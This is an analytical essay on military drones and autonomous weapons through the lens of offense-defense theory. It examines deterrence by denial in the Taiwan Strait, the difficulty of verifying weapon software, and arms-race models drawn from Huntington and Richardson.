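*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a greater advantage for attack does not always leave states worse off. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they can then deter attack cheaply. As the advantage shifts towards attack, their welfare falls and then partly recovers. But welfare in this model includes the cost of arms, and war is still likely when attack has a strong advantage.

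### Signs that a rival can see

Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought this hopeless, because whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons were plainly one or the other, even if nobody could draw the line exactly.

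Jervis largely agrees with Simon. A fort or a fixed gun is defensive because it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Weapons that rely on surprise, or that are especially good at breaking through fortifications, are more useful for attack. The same reasoning gives a rough guide to whether a drone is better suited to attack or defence.

| Sign | Suggests defence | Suggests attack | Why it may mislead |
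|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Too short to reach the rival's territory | Long enough to reach distant bases | A ship or lorry can carry a short-range drone close to its target |
| Payload | Suited to stopping vehicles or landing craft | Suited to destroying radars or runways | Owners may be able to swap payloads |
| Endurance | Long patrols over home waters | Long waits over enemy territory | The same endurance allows both |
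| Basing and launchers | Fixed sites covering invasion routes | Mobile launchers near the border | Mobile launchers also survive a first strike better |
| Numbers | Enough to cover likely invasion routes | More than defence seems to require | The extra drones may be there to replace losses |
| Exercises | Repelling an invasion | Destroying air defences before an advance | Defenders also practise counter-attacks |

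Range used to be one of the best signs of whether a weapon was meant for attack or defence, but concealed launchers have made it less reliable. According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026), the American company DZYNE has developed a drone swarm that travels in and launches from a standard shipping container. The ten-foot version holds 16 drones, and the forty-foot version about a hundred. Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, which used drones launched from lorries, showed that a state has to measure the range of a rival's drones from wherever their launcher might go.

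Judging by numbers can also cause alarm. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to limit Japan to 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, while Japan wanted 70 percent. A Japanese spokesman argued that the Americans would insist on the lower figure only if they wanted to be able to attack. Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because governments underestimate how threatening their own forces look to others.

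Defensive weapons do not prove that a state's plans are defensive either. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to protect its advancing troops.

### What software hides

None of these signs shows how much a drone can do without its operator. Altmann and Sauer point out that remotely controlled and autonomous weapons may look identical and may differ only in a checkbox on a screen. Counting the weapons or measuring their parts would not show which ones are autonomous. They do not expect any government to let outsiders inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspection.

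Autonomy alone does not show that a weapon is meant for attack. A sea mine that explodes without human approval may be purely defensive, and a remotely controlled bomber may still have offensive uses. But new software can make an existing drone more useful for attack. It could remove a limit that kept the drone over home waters, enable it to recognise radars as well as landing craft, or allow it to keep fighting deep inside enemy territory after jamming cuts its link. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* notes that software updates can change capabilities without any visible change to physical infrastructure.

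Jervis expected governments to get some warning of aggression because attack weapons usually take a long time to build and are hard to hide. A physical limit on a weapon reassures a rival for about as long as the owner would need to remove the limit. Fitting larger fuel tanks to a thousand drones might take months, but loading new software onto them might take an afternoon. A cautious rival therefore has to judge a drone by the most dangerous software it could run, and that judgement may give the rival a reason to arm.

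As an alternative to inspecting software, Altmann and Sauer suggest putting a "glass box" in every relevant weapon to record its sensor data and its communications with its operators. After a suspicious attack, other governments could ask the owner to give encrypted records to an international body, which would check whether a person had controlled the choice of target. Such checks might discourage cheating on a treaty that required human control. But they would be possible only after an attack, and only if the records survived. They also would not reveal whether the owner had bought the weapon for attack or defence, since a person can approve targets in an invasion too.

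Inspection is declining even for weapons that are easier to check than autonomous ones. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that the growth of independent inspection between the 1970s and 1990s has since reversed. Altmann and Sauer still hope that a ban on autonomous weapons would benefit governments enough to make them invest in solving the verification problem.

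### Which side drones favour

Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, argues that autonomy has no single effect on the balance between attack and defence, because engineers can add it to almost any weapon. Kallenborn identifies four factors that matter:

- **Application.** Mines and the automatic guns that protect ships are mainly defensive, while weapons that hunt radars are mainly offensive. Any use that seriously threatened nuclear submarines would have an outsized effect, because it would weaken a country's ability to retaliate.
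- **Reliability.** Unreliable weapons probably favour the defender, who knows the ground and can arrange it to confuse the attacker's machines. Russia's uncrewed Uran-9 combat vehicle struggled in Syria to see enemies more than two kilometres away.
- **Cost of war.** Governments may start wars more readily if they risk fewer of their own people.
- **Affordability.** Defensive weapons may be cheaper because they need not move far and can operate on a battlefield their owner already knows, so defenders may be able to buy more of them.

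The argument from lower casualties does not belong with the other three arguments, because lower casualties do not make territory easier to take. The argument from reliability also weakens as software improves, though a defender can still use decoys.

The most detailed case against an advantage for attack comes from research on air defence. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examines the claim that drones evade radar because they are small, slow and low-flying. Small size helps less than one might expect, because the distance at which a radar can detect an object varies with the fourth root of how strongly it reflects radar waves. A drone that reflects a sixteenth as much as another aircraft is still visible at half the distance. Radars are often set to ignore slow objects to avoid tracking birds, but operators can change that setting, and modern computers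 can sort through the extra signals.

Flying low helps a drone hide behind the curve of the Earth, but only from radars near the ground. A radar ten metres above the ground has a line of sight to a drone flying at 100 metres when it is up to about 54 kilometres away. For a radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres, the distance is about 430 kilometres.

Recent wars partly support the sceptics. In 2019 one side in Libya's civil war flew Chinese-made drones almost freely because its opponents had only guns and shoulder-fired missiles. After Turkey supplied those opponents with better missiles and radars, they quickly shot the drones down. Azerbaijan's Turkish-made drones were very effective against Armenia in 2020, but Armenia's air defences were obsolete and Turkish equipment had jammed its radars. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examines Libya, Syria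 and the Armenian war, and concludes that drones are unlikely to shift the balance towards attack because air defences and jamming can stop them.

However, both studies concentrate on large drones. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* covers only those that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off, which excludes the small drones at the front in Ukraine and the Gerans that Russia launches in large raids. Calcara and colleagues concede that large numbers of drones might favour the attacker, but reply that a defender can use numbers too, and that a single gun turret of the German Skyshield system carries 228 rounds that burst into clouds of metal in front of a target.

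Russia's later raids further support the concession. *Drone Saturation* (Jensen and Atalan, 2025) describes a shift towards wearing down an enemy by overwhelming its air defences with cheap drones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) found that Russia's long-range drones used up Ukrainian interceptors and revealed where the air defences were. These raids show that an attacker can do damage far from the front, but they don't show that it can take territory more easily.

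Drones have made ground attacks harder in Ukraine. Cheap drones have created zones where exposed movement is extremely dangerous, according to SLDinfo's *Lessons from the Drone Wars*. In *Achieving Breakthrough*, Dougherty (2026) compares advancing against masses of robotic weapons with 1914, when armies built for movement were soon digging trenches. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out that defenders suffer too, because they also need to gather forces to hold a position. But attackers usually have to move in the open, while defenders can stay under cover.

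Jensen still thinks well-planned swarms can restore the offensive, and considers in *The Art of Swarming* how US forces might use them in the Baltics, the South China Sea and Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. *Achtung Swarm* similarly proposes "swarm maneuver groups" that would fight deep in enemy territory. These are ideas for future forces, so they are weaker evidence than the fighting in Ukraine, but they give reason not to assume that the defender's advantage will last. Germany, unhappy with the settlement after the First World War, looked for a way to break the stalemate of the trenches and found one in fast armoured attacks.

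Jervis also gives a reason to be cautious about drawing lessons from a single war. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, some analysts concluded that $20,000 missiles had restored the defender's advantage over $500,000 tanks. Further study of the war cast doubt on that, and by 1978 Jervis thought no firm judgement was possible.

Jensen's work shows how hard it is to infer a weapon's purpose from the weapon alone. Jensen's earlier *Send In the Swarm* recommended swarms to help Ukraine defend its territory by attacking the Russian artillery that was shelling its cities. A rival that saw only the drones could not know which of the two plans their owner had adopted.

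### Three kinds of drone

The answers to Jervis's two questions differ from one drone to another.

| | Short-range coastal drone | Loitering anti-radar weapon | Long-range attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Hit landing ships near the shore | Circle until it detects a radar, then dive into it | Hit bases, factories and power stations far away |
| Side it favours | Defender | Usually the attacker | Attacker in bombardment, but it cannot take territory |
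| Can a rival tell its purpose? | Usually, from its range and basing | Often, from its sensor | Rarely, because both attackers and defenders want it |
| Nearest of Jervis's cases | Doubly stable | Aggression possible, with some warning | Doubly dangerous |

The coastal drone resembles the short-range naval forces that Jervis considered useful only for coastal defence. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A drone with a range of 80 kilometres, launched from Taiwan's main island, could hit an approaching invasion fleet but not the Chinese mainland. China could put the same drone on a ship and use it to support a landing. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) identifies uses for Chinese drones in a war over Taiwan, as well as for Taiwanese and American ones.

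An anti-radar weapon is more threatening because destroying radars opens the way for aircraft and missiles, which lowers its owner's F. A large purchase might therefore give a rival some warning. But a country facing invasion could also use these weapons against the air defences protecting the advancing troops, as Israel might have done in 1973, so a modest stock is consistent with either attack or defence.

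A state's intentions are hardest to judge from its long-range attack drones. Russia uses them in a war of conquest, while Ukraine uses them to hit the air bases and factories that support the invasion. Jervis recognises that a peaceful state may want attack weapons if defence is too expensive, if it must win back lost territory, or if the enemy will not make peace until it suffers at home. Jensen and Atalan recommend strikes on Russian drone factories and launch sites as part of Ukraine's defence, alongside cheaper ways to shoot drones down. Any government that expects raids like Russia's has the same reason to buy long-range drones, but its neighbours would have reason to worry about the purchase.

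Hidden software matters most in drones with the most capable hardware. No update will let a drone with a range of 80 kilometres cross a 130-kilometre strait. But new software might enable a long-range drone that can hit only fixed targets, such as power stations, to search for mobile missile launchers, and a nuclear-armed rival would have no way to see the change.

Even weapons that cannot operate beyond a state's own territory may help it attack others. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would change their policies because they would realise that France could not come to their aid. Coastal drones could similarly protect a state from one neighbour while it attacked another. Its rivals would therefore want to know what else it was buying, such as landing ships or tanks.

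## Can large numbers of defensive drones deter attack without threatening anyone?

Taiwan could buy a hundred thousand short-range coastal drones without gaining any ability to invade China. Such a force would aim to deter an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, a strategy called deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment requires weapons that can hurt the attacker at home, which alarms the people who could be hit.

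Denial works by raising F, the attacker's cost of starting a war. If V is the value of the territory it wants, w its chance of taking it and C the cost of the fighting, then:

F = C − w × V

With V at 100, w at 0.7 and C at 40, F is −30, and the attacker prefers war to peace. If drones cut w to 0.2 and raise C to 60, F rises to 40 and the attacker prefers peace. Drones that cannot reach the attacker's territory would do it little harm if the defender started a war, so the attacker's S might be only 20. F is then above S, so fear of being attacked gives the attacker no reason to strike first.

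### Non-offensive defence in the 1980s

West German peace researchers proposed building an army on this principle. Horst Afheldt wanted to cover the country with small infantry units armed with anti-tank missiles, each defending a few square kilometres that it knew well. The army would have had no large bases for the Warsaw Pact to destroy in a first strike and no tank divisions for it to fear. Lutz Unterseher and colleagues kept some tanks but tied them to supply depots on home soil so that they could not go far beyond the border. Supporters used the term non-offensive defence for forces that were strong at home but unable to invade.

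Critics replied that an attacker could mass its tanks at one point while most of the defenders were elsewhere. The defenders also could not retake lost ground, and an attacker that risked nothing at home could try again. NATO never adopted the idea, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took up part of it in December 1988, when he announced that 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave Eastern Europe, along with river-crossing units that an invasion would need.

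Drones help answer the first criticism, that too few defenders can reach a breakthrough. If defenders spread out evenly along a 500-kilometre border and their missiles fly four kilometres, only 1.6 percent of them can fire at a single breakthrough. With drones that fly 50 kilometres, 20 percent can. Drones do less to answer the other two criticisms, since they cannot hold ground and a purely defensive force still does not threaten the attacker's homeland.

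### Four layers in the Taiwan Strait

In the 1990s Taiwan gave up its ambition to retake the mainland, and it is already close to a non-offensive defence. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for adding drones. It builds on the "porcupine strategy" that William Murray of the US Naval War College proposed in 2008, which called for many small, mobile weapons instead of a few expensive ships and jets.

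Taiwan's forces would hide to survive China's opening bombardment rather than try to stop it, then attack the invasion fleet during the crossing. The attacks would begin about 80 kilometres out and grow denser towards the beaches.

| Distance from shore | Weapon | Proposed range | Could it reach the mainland from Taiwan's main island? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | One-way attack drones | At least 300 km | Yes |
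| | Drone boats | About 750 km | Yes, as far as ports and anchorages |
| | Underwater drones | 100 km | No |
| 40 to 5 km | Medium-range attack drones | 50 to 100 km | No |
| | Multirotor drones that lay mines | 80 km | No |
| Last 5 km and the beach | Small drones steered through an onboard camera | About 5 km | No |

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 one-way drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit two or three. China has more than 140 large surface warships. At that rate, damaging 140 would take 14 mixed raids and 700 Harpoons, and Taiwan has ordered only 400. Using drones alone would take between 4,700 and 7,000 drones. The estimate assumes fairly unreliable drones, and later raids might do better as the ships ran out of interceptors.

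Taiwan would not need to hit every ship, because China's navy can reportedly land only about 19,000 troops in one trip. It could land 95,000 in five trips without losses. If it lost a fifth of its remaining landing ships on the way in on each trip, it would land about 51,000, and if it lost two-fifths, about 26,000. Civilian ferries would add to these numbers but are easier to sink.

Published wargames provide limited evidence about drones. In CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, Seth Jones reports that Taiwan used up its anti-ship cruise missiles within a week in multiple games, which strengthens the case for a cheaper weapon but does not show that drones could replace the missiles. *The Race to Amass the Most Drones* (Klare, 2023) describes a 2022 CNAS game in which the team playing China, facing defeat, set off a nuclear explosion near Hawaii. This result complicates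 the case for deterrence by denial, since a successful defence may leave the attacker desperate. However, the game concerned a war already under way and did not specifically examine autonomous weapons.

### Orders and deliveries

The American version of the plan came first. Admiral Paparo said in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" to buy time for other forces to arrive. Many of the drones were to come from Replicator, a programme that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023 to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Pentagon aimed to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems by August 2025. Early that year, according to Choi (2025), an official said the first drones were on track, but press reports in the autumn put deliveries in the hundreds. In 2026 CSIS still found the United States short of aerial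 and underwater drones for a long war with China, and counted about $32 billion of American arms that Taiwan had ordered but not received.

Taiwan's own programme has larger targets, but its funding is disputed. In May 2026 the legislature cut a special defence budget from NT$1.25 trillion to NT$780 billion (Nishanth P and Sankar, *Taiwan passes scaled-back defence spending bill*) and removed the money for Taiwanese-made drones. The cabinet then proposed a separate NT$210 billion (about $6.6 billion) to buy 208,200 coastal attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats by the end of 2031 (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The opposition majority rejected this in August and passed its own act, which allows NT$40 billion a year for six years and does not exclude imported models (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan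 in limbo*, describes the result as uncertain. The cabinet has since sought NT$55.9 billion for 2027 to buy more than 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones and 100 one-way boats (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

Factory capacity may limit Taiwan more than money does. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that Taiwan can make 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a government goal of 180,000 a year by 2028. At 10,000 a year, making the 208,200 attack drones would take almost 21 years. The navy does not plan to invite bids for batches of its boats until 2028, with later phases running to 2033, according to Taiwan Security Monitor.

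Plans for NATO's eastern border put more emphasis on shooting drones down. Norway, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced a "drone wall" in May 2024. After about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, the European Commission proposed a wider network of sensors, jammers and interceptors that would start operating by the end of 2026 and be fully operational a year later. Poland is also spending about 10 billion zloty (roughly $2.5 billion) on border fortifications, which, like the sensors, jammers and interceptors, could not be used to invade Russia.

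NATO's other forces could still threaten Russia, however. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the US Army in Europe, presented a plan to defend the eastern flank with uncrewed systems and shared data. He also said that NATO could now capture Kaliningrad faster than ever before. A Russian planner is unlikely to judge the drone wall separately from the army behind it. The 1980s reformers would have agreed, since they wanted defensive weapons to replace tanks rather than supplement them.

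NATO is also still learning how to use what it has. Fink and Westlake (2026) argue in *NATO Drones* that the alliance has not consistently built coordinated autonomy, in which one operator supervises several drones, into its doctrine, purchasing and training. Their company develops such software, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but its product has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine.

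### What the Ukrainian front shows

Ukraine is the best evidence that drones can stop an advance. The military historian Eliot Cohen, introducing Jones and Daniels's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025), writes that drones paralysed vehicle movement at the front. At sea, Ukraine had almost no navy left, but uncrewed boats and submersibles helped it halt Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which lost more than 30 percent of its strength.

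Ukraine's drone defence has still let some attackers through. Russia captured several thousand square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, often by sending soldiers forward in twos and threes. Mines and artillery also played a major part in stopping larger attacks. Ukraine's advance into Kursk in 2024 succeeded against a thin defence, so a country's drones are not much use unless crews are ready where the attack comes.

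An invasion of Taiwan would be easier to defend against than a land attack in one respect. The attackers would need ships to cross 170 kilometres of open water, whereas soldiers on land can slip through a wood on foot, and only a few of Taiwan's beaches can take a large landing. But the losses of Russia's fleet are at best a rough guide to what an invasion fleet would lose, because Russia's ships did not have to fight their way to a beach on a fixed day behind a screen of escorts, jammers and decoys.

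The war in Ukraine provides no evidence that drones deter attack. Russia invaded before Ukraine had them in large numbers and has kept attacking since. Its persistence shows that a government can accept enormous losses for small gains once it has committed itself to a war. Nobody can tell from this record whether Russia would still have invaded in 2022 if Ukraine had had a million drones ready.

### Arriving too late or too visibly

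The Taipei Times (2024) described an American plan to send the drones once the invasion fleet began to cross. A fleet sailing at 28 kilometres an hour would cross in about six hours, while a propeller drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour from Guam, some 2,700 kilometres away, would take almost 15. The drones therefore have to be nearby beforehand, and CSIS recommends positioning forces and stocks in the region now.

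If the drones are not in place when a crisis begins, the United States will want to rush them in, which can make an attack more likely even though the drones are defensive. Suppose China's F is −10 today and will be 30 once the drones arrive next week. If China's government was undecided, it now has a reason to invade at once, although nobody has threatened it. It could also attack the ships and aircraft bringing the drones. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) reports that Chinese defence experts already recommend shipborne lasers, better jamming and targeting American supply lines.

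Mines raise the same difficulty. Pettyjohn and Campbell think Taiwan should decide early whether to mine the approaches to its beaches, because Chinese aircraft would hunt minelaying ships once a war began. Laying mines in a crisis would look like preparation for war and might endanger civilian shipping, but if Taiwan waits, it might not lay enough.

Switching on the outer layer would be harder still. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the drones must be able to finish their missions without human control, because jamming would cut their links. In Pettyjohn and Campbell's design, they attack any ship they meet in their area. That may be reasonable against an invasion fleet, but it would endanger merchant ships in the strait, one of the world's busiest shipping routes. Taiwan therefore could not activate the drones as a warning and would have to wait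 until it was sure an attack was coming, perhaps only a few hours before it began.

### The price of a longer range

The short-range drones in the inner layers come close to the ideal of the 1980s, but the outer layer does not. Pettyjohn and Campbell give the attack drones a range of 300 kilometres so that crews can launch them from all over Taiwan, which makes the launchers harder to find. The boats need a range of 750 kilometres to leave from the east coast and attack from several directions. These ranges help protect the force from a first strike, but they also let it reach China.

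This conflict between surviving and not threatening is the proposal's main weakness, though it is easy to exaggerate. A warhead of 50 to 100 kilograms can wreck a ship's radar or a parked aircraft, but a few thousand could not disarm a country with China's missile forces. China's S would rise somewhat but stay far below its F.

American drones are a larger worry. Unless US troops are stationed in Taiwan, their drones have to fly further, so they cost more and there are fewer of them. CSIS's list of possible targets for the concept includes Chinese air defences and missile silos as well as ships. A plan to strike silos is not purely defensive, and because China has nuclear weapons, it could revive the pressure to launch missiles before they are destroyed, which a denial strategy should avoid.

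China could also use small drones to support a landing. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese analysts have studied the cheap attack drones and swarm tactics used in Ukraine.

### Attrition and blockade

China would probably try to exhaust the defence before landing anyone. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that it could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours in search of launchers. It could also send militia boats with radar reflectors to draw fire. Weapons that attack any ship are especially easy to waste on such decoys. If half the vessels in the outer zone were decoys and the drones could not tell them apart, half the hits would achieve nothing. Taiwan could absorb this waste with cheap drones, but only if it had very large stocks, since it could not count on imports once the fighting began.

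A blockade would avoid most of the defences. China could stop merchant ships well to the east of Taiwan, where only the drone boats and the longest-range aircraft could reach, and its coastguard could do this without firing a shot. By August 2026 China was already expanding what FAPA's *Taiwan's Legislature Passes US$7.56B Drone Act* (2026) calls a "quasi-quarantine" around the island. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, but if it used its drones to break a blockade, it might be the side that fired first.

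In the model, a blockade raises Taiwan's G, the cost of a standoff that ends without an attack. With F at 80 and S at 100, raising G from 0 to 50 lowers Taiwan's strike threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. Stores of fuel and food would lower G more than extra drones would.

### When both sides can afford to wait

The table compares two versions of the same drone programme, with invented values for a purely defensive owner and a rival that fears attack.

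| | Short-range drones, dispersed in peacetime | Long-range drones, sent forward in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's F and S | 90 and 70 | 60 and 100 |
| Owner's threshold | None: striking first never pays | 0.6 |
| Rival's F and S | 70 and 20 | 40 and 80 |
| Rival's threshold | None: striking first never pays | 0.5 |

In the first version, the owner loses more by starting a war than by being attacked, because its drones work only against an enemy that comes to them. For this to hold, it must keep enough drones hidden and ready that an opening bombardment cannot destroy them, and enough supplies to last through a blockade. It must also limit the number of drones that can reach its rival's bases, and avoid pairing them with an army that could exploit the damage. Taiwan could meet this last condition more easily than NATO, but would find it harder to keep enough supplies.

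Even then, the rival has to be content with the status quo. Easton reports that some Chinese observers see the American plan as a ploy to erode China's determination to use force against Taiwan. They are largely right about its purpose. Beijing may fear that a Taiwan it cannot invade will declare independence, which it would count as a loss even if no drone ever crossed the strait. Taiwan's government could promise not to declare independence, but the better its defences became, the less Beijing could do if a later government broke the promise.

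## Does competition in military software produce an unstable arms race?

If China builds the shipborne lasers and jammers that its defence experts recommend against drones in the Taiwan Strait, Taiwan and the United States will want drones that can get past them, and China will then want something to stop those. Arms race stability depends on whether exchanges like this die down or keep growing. Much of the competition is now in software, which a government can change faster than it can change a ship and which its rival cannot see.

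### Races in numbers and races in quality

*Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in weapons by two states, caused by conflicting aims or mutual fear. It separates races in numbers, in which each side adds more of what it already has, from races in quality, in which each side replaces old weapons with better ones. France and Germany ran a race in numbers for much of the time between 1871 and 1914. In 1889 France reorganised its army and made more young men liable to serve, and Germany responded by adding 20,000 soldiers the next year.

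Huntington claimed that arms races in numbers end in war more often than races in quality. Races in numbers take ever more money and men from civilian life, so governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice, until war may seem no worse than continuing. The richer or more determined side also tends to pull ahead for good, which tempts the other to attack before it is too late. In a race in quality, each new weapon gives both sides a fresh start. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line to France's 45, but by 1858 each had 29 steam-powered ones. France then took the lead in ironclads, with 15 built or under construction in May 1861 to Britain's seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, by 19 to 13, and the two countries had not fought.

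Huntington listed 13 arms races since 1840. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the article in 1987, its editor classified each race by whether it was in numbers, quality or both. Four of the six races in numbers alone ended in war, compared with one of the six that mixed numbers and quality. The thirteenth, the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union, was mainly qualitative and ended peacefully a few years after the reprint.

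This evidence is weaker than it looks. Four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War, so they are hardly separate cases. The list also treats the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, although the two countries were at war two years later. As the editor noted, the cause may also run the other way, because a government that expects to fight soon will buy weapons that already exist.

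Huntington thought war was most likely in the opening phase of an arms race, when neither side knows how the other will respond. He also described races with rapid innovation as "always beginning, never ending", which suggests that the risk of war in them stays high. He nevertheless expected the tendency towards equality to matter more. Whether it does for software depends on how quickly a rival can catch up.

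### Richardson's equations

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with two equations. Let x and y be the military spending of two countries:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which spending changes. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and m and n measure how strongly the burden of its own spending holds it back. The numbers g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would make each country arm even if the other had no weapons. Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which gives:

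x = (ng + ah) / (mn − ab)

If g and h are positive, spending settles at this level when mn is greater than ab and grows without limit otherwise. In the table, both countries start at zero, with g and h at 1 and m and n at 0.6, so mn is 0.36.

| Each country's spending | a = b = 0.5 (ab = 0.25) | a = b = 0.8 (ab = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| After 10 years | 6.3 | 32 |
| After 20 years | 8.6 | 268 |
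| In the long run | Settles at 10 | Never settles |

Whether the race settles depends only on the product of a and b, so one country can stop a runaway race by reacting less. If a stays at 0.8 but b falls to 0.4, ab is 0.32 and the race settles, though at the high levels of 35 and 25.

This model fits hidden progress in software badly because it assumes that each country reacts to what the other has, when a country can react only to what it thinks the other has. Even soldiers are hard to count. In 1914, according to Huntington, the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. If both countries in the settled case overestimate each other by 20 percent, each behaves as if its reaction were 0.6 instead of 0.5, and ab reaches 0.36, the edge of stability. Larger overestimates produce a runaway race that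 would have settled if both countries had estimated accurately. Underestimates slow the race until the countries discover their error.

A 20 percent error in measuring AI capability would be modest. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), lists several yardsticks, including deployed military systems, research spending and manufacturing capacity. People agree so little about which ones matter that an analyst can support almost any conclusion by choosing among them.

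Richardson's braking terms also describe software poorly. A navy's thousandth ship costs about as much as its first, but copying a program to a thousandth drone costs almost nothing. Chips, test ranges and engineers still cost money, so expense still slows the race, but less. Much of the progress comes from companies developing AI for civilian customers, so in Richardson's terms, g rises every year whatever the rival does. Two armies can therefore improve side by side without either reacting to the other.

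### How long a software lead lasts

Huntington expected rivals to stay roughly equal partly because weapons took so long to produce. If a country needs several years to turn a design into a large force, news of it will leak, and its rival can start its own programme in time. Software can remove that delay. A country that has spent years building drones could load a better targeting program onto all of them within days, if their sensors and processors can support it. Its rival might not learn of the improvement until the drones attacked.

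Altmann and Sauer doubt that technological leaders can keep their advantage for long, because others can copy software effortlessly and steal it through computer networks. Autonomous weapons also require few things that other governments could control, whereas nuclear weapons require ores, centrifuges and a huge state effort. The laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. The number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and Altmann and Sauer thought any of them could produce a crude autonomous weapon. Hamas, Hizbullah and the Islamic State had already used armed drones.

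However, a stolen program may not stay useful. Kasapoğlu describes Ukraine's store of combat data as a strategic asset for training AI. Whoever steals a trained program benefits from the data used to train it, but needs new data when the enemy changes its camouflage or jamming. An army at war collects that data every day, while an army at peace has to rely on exercises, allies or spies, so its software may fall behind even if it started with a perfect copy.

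### Adaptation in weeks

The war in Ukraine provides the best estimates of how fast this competition can move. CEPA reports that Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, concluded that Ukraine and Russia were developing new drones and new defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko estimated that a cycle typically takes a few months, but sometimes a few weeks. The earlier arms races that Huntington dates were much slower.

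| Innovation | Time until the rival's answer |
|---|---|
| French steam battleship, 1850 | 2 years |
| French ironclad, November 1859 | 13 months |
| American atomic bomb, 1945 | 4 years |
| American hydrogen bomb | 10 months |
| Drones and counter-drone defences in Ukraine | 2 weeks to 3 months |

The comparison is rough, because matching a battleship takes more work than finding a way to jam a drone. Software is also not the only reason for the speed. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia tests changes to the Geran's navigation, communications, engine and warhead in combat, drops the failures and puts the successes into production, all in weeks rather than years. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) finds that Ukraine has similarly cut development from years to weeks or even days.

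Neither side has gained a lasting lead from these innovations, which fits Huntington's view that rapid innovation keeps rivals roughly equal. But the two sides still compete in numbers too. The Australian Army Research Centre counts about 5,000 drones from seven Ukrainian companies in 2022 and 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Better software makes each cheap drone more useful, which is a reason to buy more.

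Ukraine is also weak evidence about peacetime. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the war as an intense technological competition in rapid adaptation. Ukrainian engineers learn within days whether an idea works because the enemy is trying to defeat it, and they accept failures that a peacetime army would not. China and the United States lack that daily test, so even if their programmers work just as fast, neither government can be sure which of its updates are improvements.

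An army that tries to match Ukraine's pace in peacetime will be tempted to test less. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety and gave an example from before the AI era. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Such pressure can arise even if the number of weapons isn't growing, so a race that appears stable in Richardson's equations could still leave both sides with large numbers of unreliable weapons.

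### Does the spending look like a race?

Altmann and Sauer predicted in 2017 that autonomous weapons were "bound to foment an arms race". They expected rivals to speed up development as soon as a clear military advantage seemed close, partly because neither would know how far the other had got. They also thought other countries would find it easy to follow once one leading country deployed the weapons.

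Scharre replied that military AI did not fit the term "arms race". He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two countries' military spending to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race was above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 25. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre thought AI was more like electricity than a missile, and that the competition was better described as a security dilemma, in which each side automates to keep up with the other.

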